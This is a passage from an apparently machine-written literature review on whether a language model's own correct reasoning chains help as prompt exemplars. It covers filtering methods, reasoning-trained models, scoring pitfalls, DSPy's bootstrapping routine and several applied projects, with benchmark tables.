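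There is good evidence that the correctness filter misses an important flaw in chains used for training. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared chains that a model wrote with and without seeing the answer, using the same problems, filter and training recipe. Every chain passed the filter, but fine-tuning on those written with the answer in view gave worse results. The flaw may matter less in prompts, where chains written with the answer in view did about as well as others on most of Wan and colleagues' BBH tasks.

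### Testing chains as exemplars

A method that transfers to other problems when run as a program can still fail when a model reads it as an example. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes an exemplar about making two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8 with the smallest possible difference. The new question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model copied the idea of two groups that each add up to about 18, which doesn't fit the new problem. A more direct test would be to put the reasoning chain in a prompt and see whether the model solves other questions.

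*Reprompting* (Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic, 2023) built its prompts from 20 labelled questions per task. GPT-3.5 first wrote a zero-shot chain of reasoning for each question. A program then repeatedly picked one question, showed the model five of the others with their chains, and had it write a new chain. The new chain replaced the old one if its answer was right. The program also accepted 1% of chains with wrong answers, in case they contained something useful. Chains that are easy to follow tend to spread, because the model imitates them when it writes new ones. At the end, the program tried each chain as the only exemplar and kept the five with which the model solved the most training questions.

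Repeatedly rewriting the reasoning chains gave an average accuracy of 83.0% on five BBH tasks, compared with 70.1% for hand-written exemplars. Selecting from the original zero-shot chains by their individual training accuracy, without rewriting them, gave 72.2%, so most of the gain came from the rewriting. An older model, text-davinci-003, reached only 48.8% by itself but 81.2% when GPT-3.5 wrote the first chains. This supports the idea that a stronger model can supply the first chains and the target model can do the subsequent rewriting. However, the models are old, and the search could take up to 20,000 model calls per task.

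### Cost and the supply of similar problems

ECI2D also takes many model calls to set up. Running the programs for GSM8K takes less than a minute, but each of Llama's 6,427 correct chains needs one call to choose neighbours and three to adapt its program, which adds about 26,000 calls to the original 7,473. When a weaker model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, wrote and adapted the programs, only 24.6% of the items kept a chain and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 87.5%, four points lower than with the ordinary filter.

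Every chain also needs several labelled problems with the same structure, which is a harder requirement to meet. A set of 50 varied questions will rarely contain three for each chain. Ye and colleagues suggest that future work could generate similar problems from the original question, but each new problem would also need a reliable answer, and taking it from the model being tested would be circular.

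Both problems are smaller for a single fixed prompt, because a builder can first search for a good set of eight exemplars and then test only those. Testing each exemplar on three variants would require writing 24 short problems with answers and making 24 model calls to adapt the programs. None of these experiments included this test, but it would detect a method that works only on its own question.

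### Checking the steps

Checking each step of the reasoning doesn't require similar problems. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) used a program that recomputes the arithmetic in a chain, looks for quantities that change value without explanation, and rejects impossible results such as a negative number of people. On GSM8K, it rejected about 34% of the chains in which Qwen3 4B Thinking reached the correct answer. Checking nearly 60,000 chains took about ten minutes of ordinary computing time.

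Zhang calls the rejected chains lucky guesses, but some may simply contain a slip that the model corrected later. The check also has clear gaps. It accepts a chain if at least 80% of the calculations it can read are right, so one error in five gets through. If it finds no calculations, the chain passes the arithmetic check automatically. Recomputing steps and moving the method to another problem therefore catch different faults:

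| Fault in a chain with the right answer | Recomputing the arithmetic | Trying it on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the perimeter as the area | Passes, because there is nothing to recompute | Fails on almost all rectangles |
| Writes 9 × 5 = 50, then gives the answer as 45 | Fails, unless most other calculations are right | Can pass, because the program computes 45 |
| Divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | Passes | Passes, unless x is 0 in a neighbour |

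Zhang used the surviving chains for fine-tuning, not for prompts. After the first round of training, accuracy was 84.2% with step-checking and 84.8% without it. After five rounds, it was 91.0% with step-checking and 85.8% with the answer filter. The benefit came from keeping errors from building up over repeated rounds, so there is less reason to expect it when someone filters once to fill a prompt.

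A language model can check steps that contain no arithmetic. The checker in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) splits a solution into steps and judges whether each one follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Training a checker usually takes many labelled steps, as *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) points out, but *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports good results from only 8,000 machine-written examples of checking. For legal and biomedical questions, *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into formal logic and tests whether it follows from the text and any unstated assumptions. These papers use their checkers to grade solutions or select training data, so the checkers' value for choosing exemplars is still unknown.

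## Do models that already reason well still gain from exemplars?

On school mathematics, recent models gain little or nothing from exemplars when the scoring is fair. Reasoning chains in prompts first helped by getting models to write out steps, which newer models do unprompted. Models trained to reason may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and exemplars can lower their accuracy, though the largest drops occurred with long chains written by another model. Few experiments have used the target model's own correct chains. The two main ones found different gains, mostly because they reported very different accuracy without exemplars.

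### A scoring error that favoured exemplars

Part of the apparent benefit of exemplars on GSM8K came from how evaluation software extracted answers. Cheng and colleagues found that popular evaluation software took the last number in a model's output as its answer. Their zero-shot prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, so the software could miss a correct boxed answer. When they extracted the answer from the box instead, zero-shot accuracy rose above few-shot accuracy.

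They also blanked out parts of eight exemplars while keeping the old scoring. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", and fell further when they replaced the reasoning too. Keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped a little. Blanking out everything returned accuracy to the uncorrected zero-shot level. This suggests the exemplars were mostly showing the model how to end its answer.

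With the corrected scoring, the researchers compared the zero-shot prompt with eight exemplars picked in seven different ways, including at random and by length. On both GSM8K and MATH, exemplars generally did no better than the zero-shot prompt. When the researchers tried other numbers of exemplars, the few gains were around 0.2 points. Some weak or old models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and LLaMA2-7B, still gained clearly. But Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B did best without exemplars, so even a small model can do without them on these problems.

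Exemplars with better reasoning chains helped only slightly. Those from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, or from the large Qwen2.5-Max usually beat the standard exemplars, but they beat the zero-shot prompt in only a few cases. Cheng and colleagues did not prompt any reasoning-trained models.

They conclude that strong models largely ignore exemplars, partly because scrambling the words or replacing half the tokens with "XXX" rarely did much harm, but their error counts suggest otherwise. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 questions wrong without exemplars and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions, so the exemplars fixed 92 answers and spoiled 91. A change of wording might shift as many answers, so this doesn't show that the model learned anything from the exemplars, only that it didn't ignore them. With so many answers changing in both directions, the standard error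 of the difference is about one percentage point, and the experiment could easily miss a gain of that size.

### A model's own correct chains against no exemplars

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly tested exemplars that models had written themselves. They used three models: Mathstral, which the French company Mistral tuned for mathematics, and two general-purpose models. Each model attempted all of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and the researchers kept the reasoning chains that reached correct answers. They drew exemplars from these at random and averaged the results over ten draws. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set. When the prompt included exemplars, a second prompt extracted the final answer.

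| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| 8 solutions from the dataset | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| 8 own chains, written from the question only | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| 8 own chains, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |
| 16 own chains, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.2% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

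With eight of its own step-by-step chains, each model scored within 0.6 points of the zero-shot prompt that used the same sentence. Llama gained 3.0 points with 16 exemplars, the only sizeable gain in the experiment. Mathstral scored 12.5 points higher with its own chains than with the dataset's solutions, but still slightly lower than with the zero-shot prompt. A study that compared only the two kinds of exemplar would have reported a large improvement.

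The answer extraction method can also create a false trend. With a simple rule that matched the dataset's answer format, Qwen scored 3.0% with one dataset exemplar and 81.1% with 16. When a second prompt extracted the answers from the same outputs, the scores were 86.9% and 84.5%. Qwen had learned the format from the additional exemplars, while its actual accuracy fell slightly.

Pushkin and colleagues think that exemplars guide a model but also distract it, because it has to adapt to their style and format. On this view, the distraction matters more as models need less guidance. This would explain why a model's own chains do less harm than the dataset's solutions. The trend in the paper's title is harder to establish from three models. Qwen had the highest accuracy and gained slightly from its own chains, while Mathstral scored lower and lost slightly. The paper's text also overstates the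 harm to Qwen. It gives Qwen's best score with dataset solutions as 83.4%, but the results table shows 87.6%.

Filtering the chains more strictly made little difference here. The researchers cut off any text after the solution and dropped chains that seemed to reach the right answer through incomplete reasoning. For chains written after "Let's think step by step", this changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Llama gained 0.7 to 2.2 points from the filter when its chains came from prompts containing only the question, which had produced messier solutions.

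### Long traces from another model

Reasoning-trained models did much worse with exemplars in *From Harm to Help*. For each test question, the researchers retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning for them into the prompt. The target models were three from the Qwen3 series and two that had learned to reason from R1's own output (R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 32B). All five lost accuracy:

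| Exemplars | Drop on AIME 2025 | Drop on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One | Roughly 6% to 16% | 1% to 5% |
| Three | Up to 35% | 4% to 8% |

The researchers name two causes. One is copying, where the model treats a similar question as the same one, as in the earlier example with the digits 1 to 8. The other is failing to transfer the exemplar's strategy to the new question. In one of their examples, the exemplar calculates how far an unstable particle travels by finding its lifetime at rest, lengthening it for time dilation, and multiplying by the speed. The new question needs all three steps, but the model skipped the second and got a distance that was too short. In another, an exemplar about people who can't sit together lists the forbidden pairs. The new question forbids choosing three chairs in a row, but the model wrongly ruled out any two in a row. These examples show that such mistakes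 happen, but not how much of the drop they caused.

The exemplars can do harm at two points. If D is the set of exemplars, x the question, z the model's reasoning and y its answer, then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

so D can affect the reasoning, the answer or both. The researchers let two of the models reason with one exemplar in the prompt, then removed it before the model wrote its answer. Accuracy rose but stayed below the zero-shot level, which suggests that the exemplar had already damaged the reasoning.

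Lack of space may also have contributed to the drops. The researchers report a maximum context of 32,000 tokens, which has to hold both the prompt and the model's output. On AIME, the exemplars averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning and 750 of solution, so three of them would leave around 12,000 tokens. Without exemplars, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B used about 15,000 tokens per problem on the same exam, according to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025). If the limit applied to the runs with three exemplars, many answers would have run out of room. On GPQA, the drops were much smaller, and the model would have had plenty of space because both the exemplars and the answers were about half as long. One exemplar leaves about 25,000 tokens on AIME, so the limit is less likely to explain the losses in those runs.

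A model's own chains could cause the same problem. If a reasoning-trained model writes 15,000 tokens per problem, two complete chains nearly fill a context of this size. Someone building a prompt for such a model would do better to keep only the short solution after the reasoning, which is sometimes all a provider shows.

### Extracting the lesson before solving

The remedy in *From Harm to Help*, called Insight-to-Solve or I2S, keeps the exemplar's reasoning away from the final solution:

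1. The model compares the exemplar's question with the new one, without solving either.
2. It reads the exemplar's reasoning and extracts strategies that should carry over.
3. It solves the new question using those strategies, without seeing the exemplar's reasoning.

A longer version, I2S+, has the model look for problems in its solution and revise it, for up to three rounds. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 34% with direct answers to 48% with I2S, the largest gain in the paper, but GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning-trained model. OpenAI's o1-mini is, and it gained only 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA.

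I2S also uses more computation than a direct answer. To allow for this, the researchers compared it on the open models with self-consistency (a majority vote among several answers) without exemplars. These are the results on AIME 2025:

| Model | One answer | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
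| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

I2S beat a vote among three answers by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, less than the value of one problem, and by at most 0.2 points on GPQA. A vote among 32 answers beat I2S+ on AIME for all three models, even though the I2S+ scores appear to be the best of three revision rounds, picked after seeing the test results. Much of the improvement over a single answer may therefore come from the extra computation. The researchers report no such comparison for GPT-4.1, so it is unknown how much of its 14-point gain came from the exemplars.

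Reasoning from another model can help a strong model when it is retrieved in pieces. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) split reasoning traces into chunks and retrieved the relevant ones for each question, which raised GPT-5's accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7%. Shorter pieces may leave the model less to copy. Traces from a Gemini 2 thinking model were the most consistently useful, ahead of those two open models wrote for the same 59,000 problems.

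### From 16 exemplars to 128

The most positive results for reasoning-trained models come from long prompts. Chung and colleagues gave several models between 16 and 128 exemplars with the datasets' own, fairly short, solutions. On mathematics, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B and two Qwen3 models improved as the prompt got longer. Models without reasoning training were unstable and often got worse, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The figures for individual tasks are less regular:

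| Model and task | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 14B, detective novels | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2, detective novels | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

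Qwen3 14B gained 6.9 points on geometry, all between 64 and 128 exemplars, but got worse on detective novels. GPT-5.2 did not improve on geometry but gained 5.2 points on detective novels, or about eight questions. These are single runs, and the order of exemplars in a long prompt can change accuracy by several points, so the results are weak evidence of a trend.

The repeat runs with five random orders, described earlier, are more reliable. On number theory, Qwen3 14B kept improving up to 128 exemplars, where it reached 94.4% with its own unfiltered chains and 91.2% with the dataset's solutions. Qwen3 8B scored highest with 64 of its own chains and 2.6 points lower with 128.

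Chung and colleagues suspected that these models benefit because they can reason about the exemplars before answering. Qwen3 lets users turn its long reasoning, or thinking mode, on or off, so they compared the two settings with the same 128 exemplars:

| Task | Qwen3 8B, on | Qwen3 8B, off | Qwen3 14B, on | Qwen3 14B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 67.0% | 62.6% | 73.1% | 65.8% |
| Number theory | 84.6% | 79.8% | 91.3% | 88.2% |
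| Detective novels | 69.5% | 66.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |

Thinking helped in five of the six comparisons. However, it usually helps on hard problems even without exemplars, so this doesn't show that thinking makes exemplars useful. Testing that would require also running both settings with few exemplars, to see whether the longer prompt helps more when thinking is on.

Qwen3 14B's results on geometry also support their view. It wrote 24% fewer thinking tokens with 128 exemplars than with 16, while its accuracy rose. The exemplars may have saved it from working out a method each time. But about half of the accuracy gain remained in the earlier test that repeated one irrelevant chain, so the exemplars' methods can explain only part of the gain.

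The biggest gap in this evidence is the missing zero-shot score. The results show that 128 exemplars can be better than 16, but 16 may have been worse than none.

### Reasoning-trained models with their own filtered chains

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues tested two reasoning-trained models with exemplars taken from the models' own correct reasoning chains. For each question, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B got the eight most similar exemplars and Qwen3 8B got the four most similar. Their stricter filter, ECI2D, also tries each chain's method on neighbouring problems. The hard set is GSM-Symbolic with two clauses added to each problem.

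| Exemplars | R1-Distill 7B, GSM8K | R1-Distill 7B, hard set | Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen3 8B, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with "Let's think step by step" | 80.3% | 66.1% | 87.9% | 70.2% |
| Hand-written chains | 82.3% | 72.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Own chains, answer filter | 88.4% | 78.2% | 90.0% | 80.5% |
| Own chains, ECI2D | 92.0% | 79.7% | 94.5% | 82.2% |

Averaged across their five mathematics tests, chains that passed the ordinary answer filter beat the zero-shot prompt by 10.8 points for R1-Distill and 6.7 for Qwen3. ECI2D added another three to four points. These gains are much larger than those Pushkin and colleagues found, and at first sight they suggest that reasoning training makes a model's own chains more useful.

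However, the zero-shot scores look too low. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B scored 92.3% on GSM8K in its ordinary thinking mode without exemplars. That is 12 points above Ye and colleagues' zero-shot figure and about the same as their best result with exemplars.

Qwen2.5 7B, which both Ye and colleagues and Pushkin and colleagues tested on GSM8K, allows a closer comparison:

| Study | Zero-shot, "Let's think step by step" | 8 own correct chains | Gain |
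|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 81.9% | 91.6% | 9.7 points |
| Pushkin and colleagues | 90.9% | 91.5% | 0.6 points |

The two studies report almost the same score with exemplars, although one chose similar exemplars and the other chose them at random. Nearly all the difference between their results is in the score without exemplars. Both used greedy decoding, so the most likely cause is a difference in how they prompted the model or extracted its answers. If the exemplars only helped Ye and colleagues' program find answers that were already correct, the gain is little evidence that exemplars improve reasoning.

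The same doubt applies to the hard set, where exemplars appeared to add 10 to 12 points. Comparing the two filters is safer, because both prompts contain exemplars generated by the model itself. On the hard set, ECI2D beat the answer filter by 1.5 points for R1-Distill and 1.7 for Qwen3, and its lead was larger on the easier tests. ECI2D's exemplars also include short programs, which may account for some of the lead.

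It is also unclear how much these models used their reasoning training. Ye and colleagues capped the output at 512 tokens when generating chains and programs, and they do not mention Qwen3's thinking mode when describing the setup. R1-Distill-Qwen 7B normally writes about 1,700 tokens on a GSM8K problem, so the chains in the pool were probably much shorter than its usual reasoning.

### How the designs explain the disagreement

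The main studies differ in almost every choice that could matter:

| Study | Author of the chains | Selection | Exemplars | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | People or stronger models | Several rules | Up to 8 | About the same as zero-shot |
| Pushkin and colleagues | Target model, filtered | Random | 1 to 16 | 1.3 points lower to 3.0 higher than zero-shot |
| *From Harm to Help* | DeepSeek-R1 | Most similar | 1 to 3 | Lower than zero-shot |
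| Chung and colleagues | The datasets, or target model | Not matched to the question | 16 to 128 | Often rises with the number, no zero-shot score |
| Ye and colleagues | Target model, filtered | Most similar | 4 or 8 | Higher than a low zero-shot score |

Chain length probably explains these results better than reasoning training does. Qwen3 models lost accuracy when given one to three traces of several thousand tokens, but improved on mathematics when given dozens of short solutions. Choosing exemplars similar to the question may have made the losses worse, since they give the model more to copy. But Ye and colleagues also chose similar exemplars and saw no loss, so similarity alone doesn't cause the harm. A fair test would give one reasoning-trained model the same exemplar questions twice, once with full traces and once with short solutions.

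The benefit also depends on the task. Exemplars are unlikely to help much on GSM8K, because current models have seen a lot of similar mathematics and solve most of it without help. They can add more when the task has conventions that the model doesn't know. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested this with 500 questions about dates and clock times. Gemma 2 9B got 12.0% right without exemplars, 36.8% with two exemplars of the same question type and 41.4% with eight. The model dates from 2024, however, and part of its gain may again come from formatting, since only exact matches counted. Mistral's model scored about the same with four exemplars (36.0%) as with eight (35.8%).

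Exemplars can also show a model a good way to lay out its steps, as they did for PaLM 2 on the web-of-lies puzzle. A model that finds a good layout without exemplars has less to gain from them, and reasoning training probably makes models more likely to find one.

### Developers' advice and the newest models

Developers generally recommend trying a reasoning model without examples first. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI gives this advice for its o-series and suggests adding examples only as needed. OpenAI also told users to avoid the phrase "think step by step", because these models already reason that way. DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without exemplars because it found that exemplars can lower accuracy, according to *From Harm to Help*.

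OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result and let the model choose how to get there. A prompt full of worked solutions does nearly the opposite by prescribing a method. Examples of finished output fit this advice better because they can show the required format and leave the method open.

This advice concerns prompts in general, and OpenAI doesn't discuss exemplars that the model wrote itself and a program checked. The newest model in the experiments is GPT-5.2, which Chung and colleagues tested only with the datasets' solutions as exemplars. No one has yet measured how much a stronger model gains from its own correct chains, and on easy benchmarks it has almost no room to improve.

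A builder can easily test whether exemplars help on a particular task by comparing three prompts on the same validation questions. The first contains only the question and a precise description of the answer format, the second adds a few example answers without reasoning, and the third adds the model's own short, correct solutions. If the third does no better than the second, the exemplars are helping only with the format, and the builder can remove the reasoning from them.

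## Results from prompt-building software and applied projects

DSPy's developers reported large gains from the prompt-building library in 2023. Other groups have since used exemplars written by the model itself for software agents, company taxonomies and exam questions. Most of these projects changed several things at once, so the exemplars usually account for only part of the reported gain.

### How DSPy fills the prompts of a multi-step program

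*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a library for writing programs that call a language model several times. The programmer describes each step by its inputs and outputs, such as "question -> answer", and the library generates the prompt. One of their programs answers questions that need information from two Wikipedia articles. The model writes a search query, reads the returned passages, writes a second query, and then answers from everything it has found. The prompts for writing queries and for answering can each include exemplars.

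DSPy's BootstrapFewShot routine fills both prompts using only questions and final answers. A "teacher", by default a copy of the same program, attempts the labelled items, and a "metric", a function that scores the result, accepts or rejects each attempt. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a page of the official documentation, describes the current version:

1. The routine puts up to 16 plain labelled examples into the teacher's prompts. In the 2023 version, the default teacher started with none.
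2. It takes a labelled item, removes that item from the teacher's prompts so that the teacher can't copy the answer, and runs the whole program.
3. It records the inputs and outputs of every step.
4. It applies the metric to the run and discards the record if the run fails.
5. If the run passes, it splits the record and gives each step its own part as an exemplar.

With the default teacher, the target model writes all its own exemplars. The developers suggest a stronger model as the teacher when progress stalls.

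DSPy has these default settings:

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `max_bootstrapped_demos` | 4 | Most self-generated exemplars per step |
| `max_labeled_demos` | 16 | Most exemplars per step in total |
| `max_rounds` | 1 | Attempts per labelled item |

The name of the second setting is misleading because 16 is the total number of exemplars, so four self-generated ones leave room for 12 plain labelled ones, which contain no reasoning. Setting both numbers to four gives only exemplars with reasoning, as long as four runs pass. The developers advise against more than two or three attempts per item unless the metric is demanding, because each round adds to the cost.

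The simplified code that Khattab and colleagues published stops once it has enough exemplars. A program that is right 60% of the time would produce four exemplars after about seven items, so a single run may leave most of a large labelled set unused. The random-search version uses more of the set because it shuffles the items, builds several prompts and compares them.

### How a bad step gets through

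The routine has no labels for good search queries, so it relies on the assumption that a run with the right final answer probably contained useful ones. The correctness filter relies on the same assumption about reasoning chains.

One exemplar that Khattab and colleagues printed shows how this can fail. The question was when the first of the novels covered by the official guide to the Twilight saga came out. The first search found the Twilight series by name, but the model's next query was "When was the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels published?" That query doesn't mention Twilight and fits *The Dark Heroine*, another series in the same search results, equally well. The run still passed, perhaps because the model could produce the date without the search. In a prompt, this exemplar demonstrates a vague query. In a better exemplar from the same prompt, the model identifies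 the presenter of a documentary and then searches for "Jeremy Paxman birth year".

Suppose half of all runs have good queries and 80% of those end in the right answer. If the model also answers correctly from memory in 30% of the runs with bad queries, 73% of the runs accepted for a right answer have good queries. A stricter metric could raise this share. Khattab and colleagues give an example that accepts a run only if the answer is right and appears in a retrieved passage. If that metric cut the 30% to 5% without rejecting any correct runs with good queries, 94% of the accepted runs would have good queries.

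A builder can write such checks freely because a metric can be any function that returns a score, according to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*. A metric can inspect the record of a run. It can also be a program that calls a language model, which is useful for grading long answers that exact match can't. Some DSPy metrics need no labels. For example, a metric can accept any answer that appears in a retrieved passage, though this only shows that the answer has some support in the text.

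DSPy's developers warn in its documentation that "a flaky metric corrupts the family", meaning BootstrapFewShot and its variants. If a metric gives different verdicts on the same output, the choice of exemplars depends partly on luck. They recommend a deterministic metric or, failing that, random search with a separate validation set. Even a fairly good judge can accept wrong answers. If a program is right 60% of the time and the judge is wrong about one run in five, 14% of accepted runs are wrong, and a set of four exemplars has a 46% chance of including at least one.

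### What produced the rise from 33% to 82%

Khattab and colleagues tested three programs on GSM8K. The first asked for an answer directly, the second asked for reasoning first, and the third wrote five reasoning chains and compared them. The researchers used 200 labelled questions to make exemplars and 300 to compare prompts. These are GPT-3.5's scores on the 300 validation questions:

| Exemplars | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Five chains compared |
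|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| 8 random questions with answers | 33.1% | 63.0% | 71.7% |
| Exemplars with human-written chains | | 78.6% | |
| Self-generated, chosen by random search | 44.0% | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| Self-generated, second round | 64.7% | | |
| Several self-generated prompts combined | 62.7% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

The paper reports a rise from 33% to 82%. This compares the 33.1% score for direct answers with plain labelled exemplars to the 81.6% test score of a reasoning program that combined several self-generated prompts. That program scored 88.3% in validation. On the validation questions, asking for reasoning added 29.9 points, self-generated exemplars added another 17.3, and combining prompts added 8.0. The self-generated exemplars therefore account for a little under a third of the validation gain. Their share would be smaller if they were added before reasoning,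 since they added only 10.9 points to the direct-answer program.

However, the effects of program design and exemplars are hard to separate completely. The direct-answer program reached 64.7% after a second round because its exemplars had started to include reasoning in the answer field, which in effect turned the program into one that reasons first. The metric allowed this because it scored only the final number.

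The 30-point gain over the reasoning program without exemplars is also doubtful, because that program's 50.0% is a low score for GPT-3.5. Liang and colleagues measured 78.3% zero-shot with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Khattab and colleagues cite a published score of 80.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. The model versions may differ, but problems with the answer format could explain much of the gap between 50.0% and these scores.

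On the test set, the reasoning program scored 72.9% with self-generated exemplars and 72.4% with human-written ones, so the model matched the human chains without anyone having to write them. The self-generated set had an advantage, though, because a search had chosen it while the human-written exemplars were random. Llama 2 13B scored 43.3% with its own chains and 34.3% with human-written ones, but these scores are from validation questions that the search had also used.

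On HotPotQA, a set of questions that take more than one Wikipedia article to answer, the exemplars mattered more for GPT-3.5. The table shows test accuracy, again with 200 labelled items for building the exemplars.

| Program and exemplars | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No search, labelled exemplars | 31.5% | 21.8% |
| Two searches, labelled exemplars | 31.2% | 31.3% |
| Two searches, self-generated exemplars | 39.6% | 36.4% |

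Adding the searches didn't help GPT-3.5 until the prompts included self-generated examples. Plain labelled examples contain no search queries, so the model couldn't learn from them how to write one. Llama 2 gained more from the searches themselves. These models are old, and a current one may write good queries without any examples.

### DSPy's newer methods

DSPy's latest version, 3.5.0, was released on November 10, 2026, according to pepy.tech's *dspy-ai*. DSPy's tutorial now features GEPA, which rewrites instructions, and mentions BootstrapFewShot as an alternative. Manning's book chapter *Optimizing prompt instructions* describes GEPA and SIMBA, another recent method, as "now generally considered the strongest optimizers".

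MIPROv2, which optimizes instructions and exemplars together, also uses the older procedure. It first collects successful runs, then uses them to help draft instructions, and finally searches for a good combination of instructions and exemplars. According to DSPy, a typical simple optimization costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes. In one informal test, MIPROv2 raised a search agent's score from 24% to 51%. Since it can change both the instructions and the exemplars, that result doesn't show how much the exemplars contributed.

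### Three applied projects

Applied projects can show that self-written exemplars work as part of a larger system, but few test the filter for correct answers separately. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives agents records of earlier successful runs. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) uses model-written explanations to link concepts. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) generates wrong options for multiple-choice exams.

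| Project | Who wrote the reasoning | Filter | Closest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-4o, also the main target model | Unit tests | One hand-written run |
| Itoku and colleagues | A language model | Validation scores for short prompts, none described for long ones | Optimized instruction without exemplars |
| Alhazmi and colleagues | A language model that had seen the answers | None | The same kind of exemplars without explanations |

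### Agents that reuse successful runs

Gupta and colleagues used AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps for tasks such as sending email, making payments and shopping. The agent writes a thought, runs code and reads what the apps return, and repeats these steps until it finishes. Each exemplar is the record of a whole run.

GPT-4o attempted 147 training tasks, over several rounds if necessary, with a solved task as an exemplar once one was available. The researchers kept a run only if it passed tests of the final answer, where there was one, and of the changes in the apps. This is stricter than checking an answer, because a run also fails if it changes something it shouldn't. It doesn't exclude runs with needless detours. The agent solved 141 of the tasks, and the researchers then tested it on 168 new ones:

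| Runs in the prompt | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 21.9 |
| One hand-written run | 50.6% | 14.6 |
| One of its own, at random | 58.9% | 14.8 |
| One of its own, from the most similar task | 64.0% | 13.4 |
| Two of its own, chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 11.5 |

An exemplar picked at random from the agent's own successful runs beat the hand-written one by 8.3 points, or about 14 tasks. The hand-written exemplar was simplified and the same for every task, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. The researchers didn't try failed runs as exemplars, so the result doesn't show whether filtering them out helped.

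Choosing a similar task added five points here, though choosing similar questions had not reliably helped on reasoning problems. This is probably because a run includes the apps' responses as well as the model's own text, so it can give the model facts about how an app works, which a self-written solution to a mathematics problem can't do. The results on 417 harder tasks, which involved apps missing from the exemplars, fit this explanation. The best pair beat the hand-written run by only 5.1 points on those tasks, compared with 15.2 on the ordinary ones.

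Each additional whole run used as an exemplar adds about 100,000 tokens per task, because the agent has to process it again at every step. The researchers also tried short excerpts from earlier runs, chosen to match the agent's latest thought and shown only for the next step. These added few tokens and generally helped, but did not raise the success rate of the best pair on the ordinary tasks.

### Linking concepts at Amazon

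Itoku and colleagues wanted a model to decide whether one concept is essential to another. For example, mentoring requires verbal communication but not written communication. Four people labelled 973 pairs. All four agreed on only 22%, and they discussed the rest until they settled on final labels. The researchers scored models by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

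Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, reached an F1 of 0.97 with 200 exemplars that contained model-written explanations, compared with 0.68 for people. It had already scored 0.76 with a one-sentence instruction and no exemplars, and 0.87 after MIPRO, an earlier version of MIPROv2, optimized the instruction, so the exemplars added 0.10. No prompt used 200 labelled pairs without explanations, so the labels alone might have produced that gain.

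The human score is a poor comparison because it comes from labels people gave before they had discussed and agreed on what "essential" meant. The models' longer instructions drew on the labels or guidelines that came out of those discussions.

The 0.97 may also describe only the easier category, "not required". In the paper's agreement table, the model and the final human labels both marked 53 pairs as required, while the model alone marked nine and people alone marked seven. Calculated from the table, F1 is 0.87 for "required" and 0.97 for "not required". People later reviewed the 16 disagreements and sided with the model every time, but they could see its explanations, which may have swayed them.

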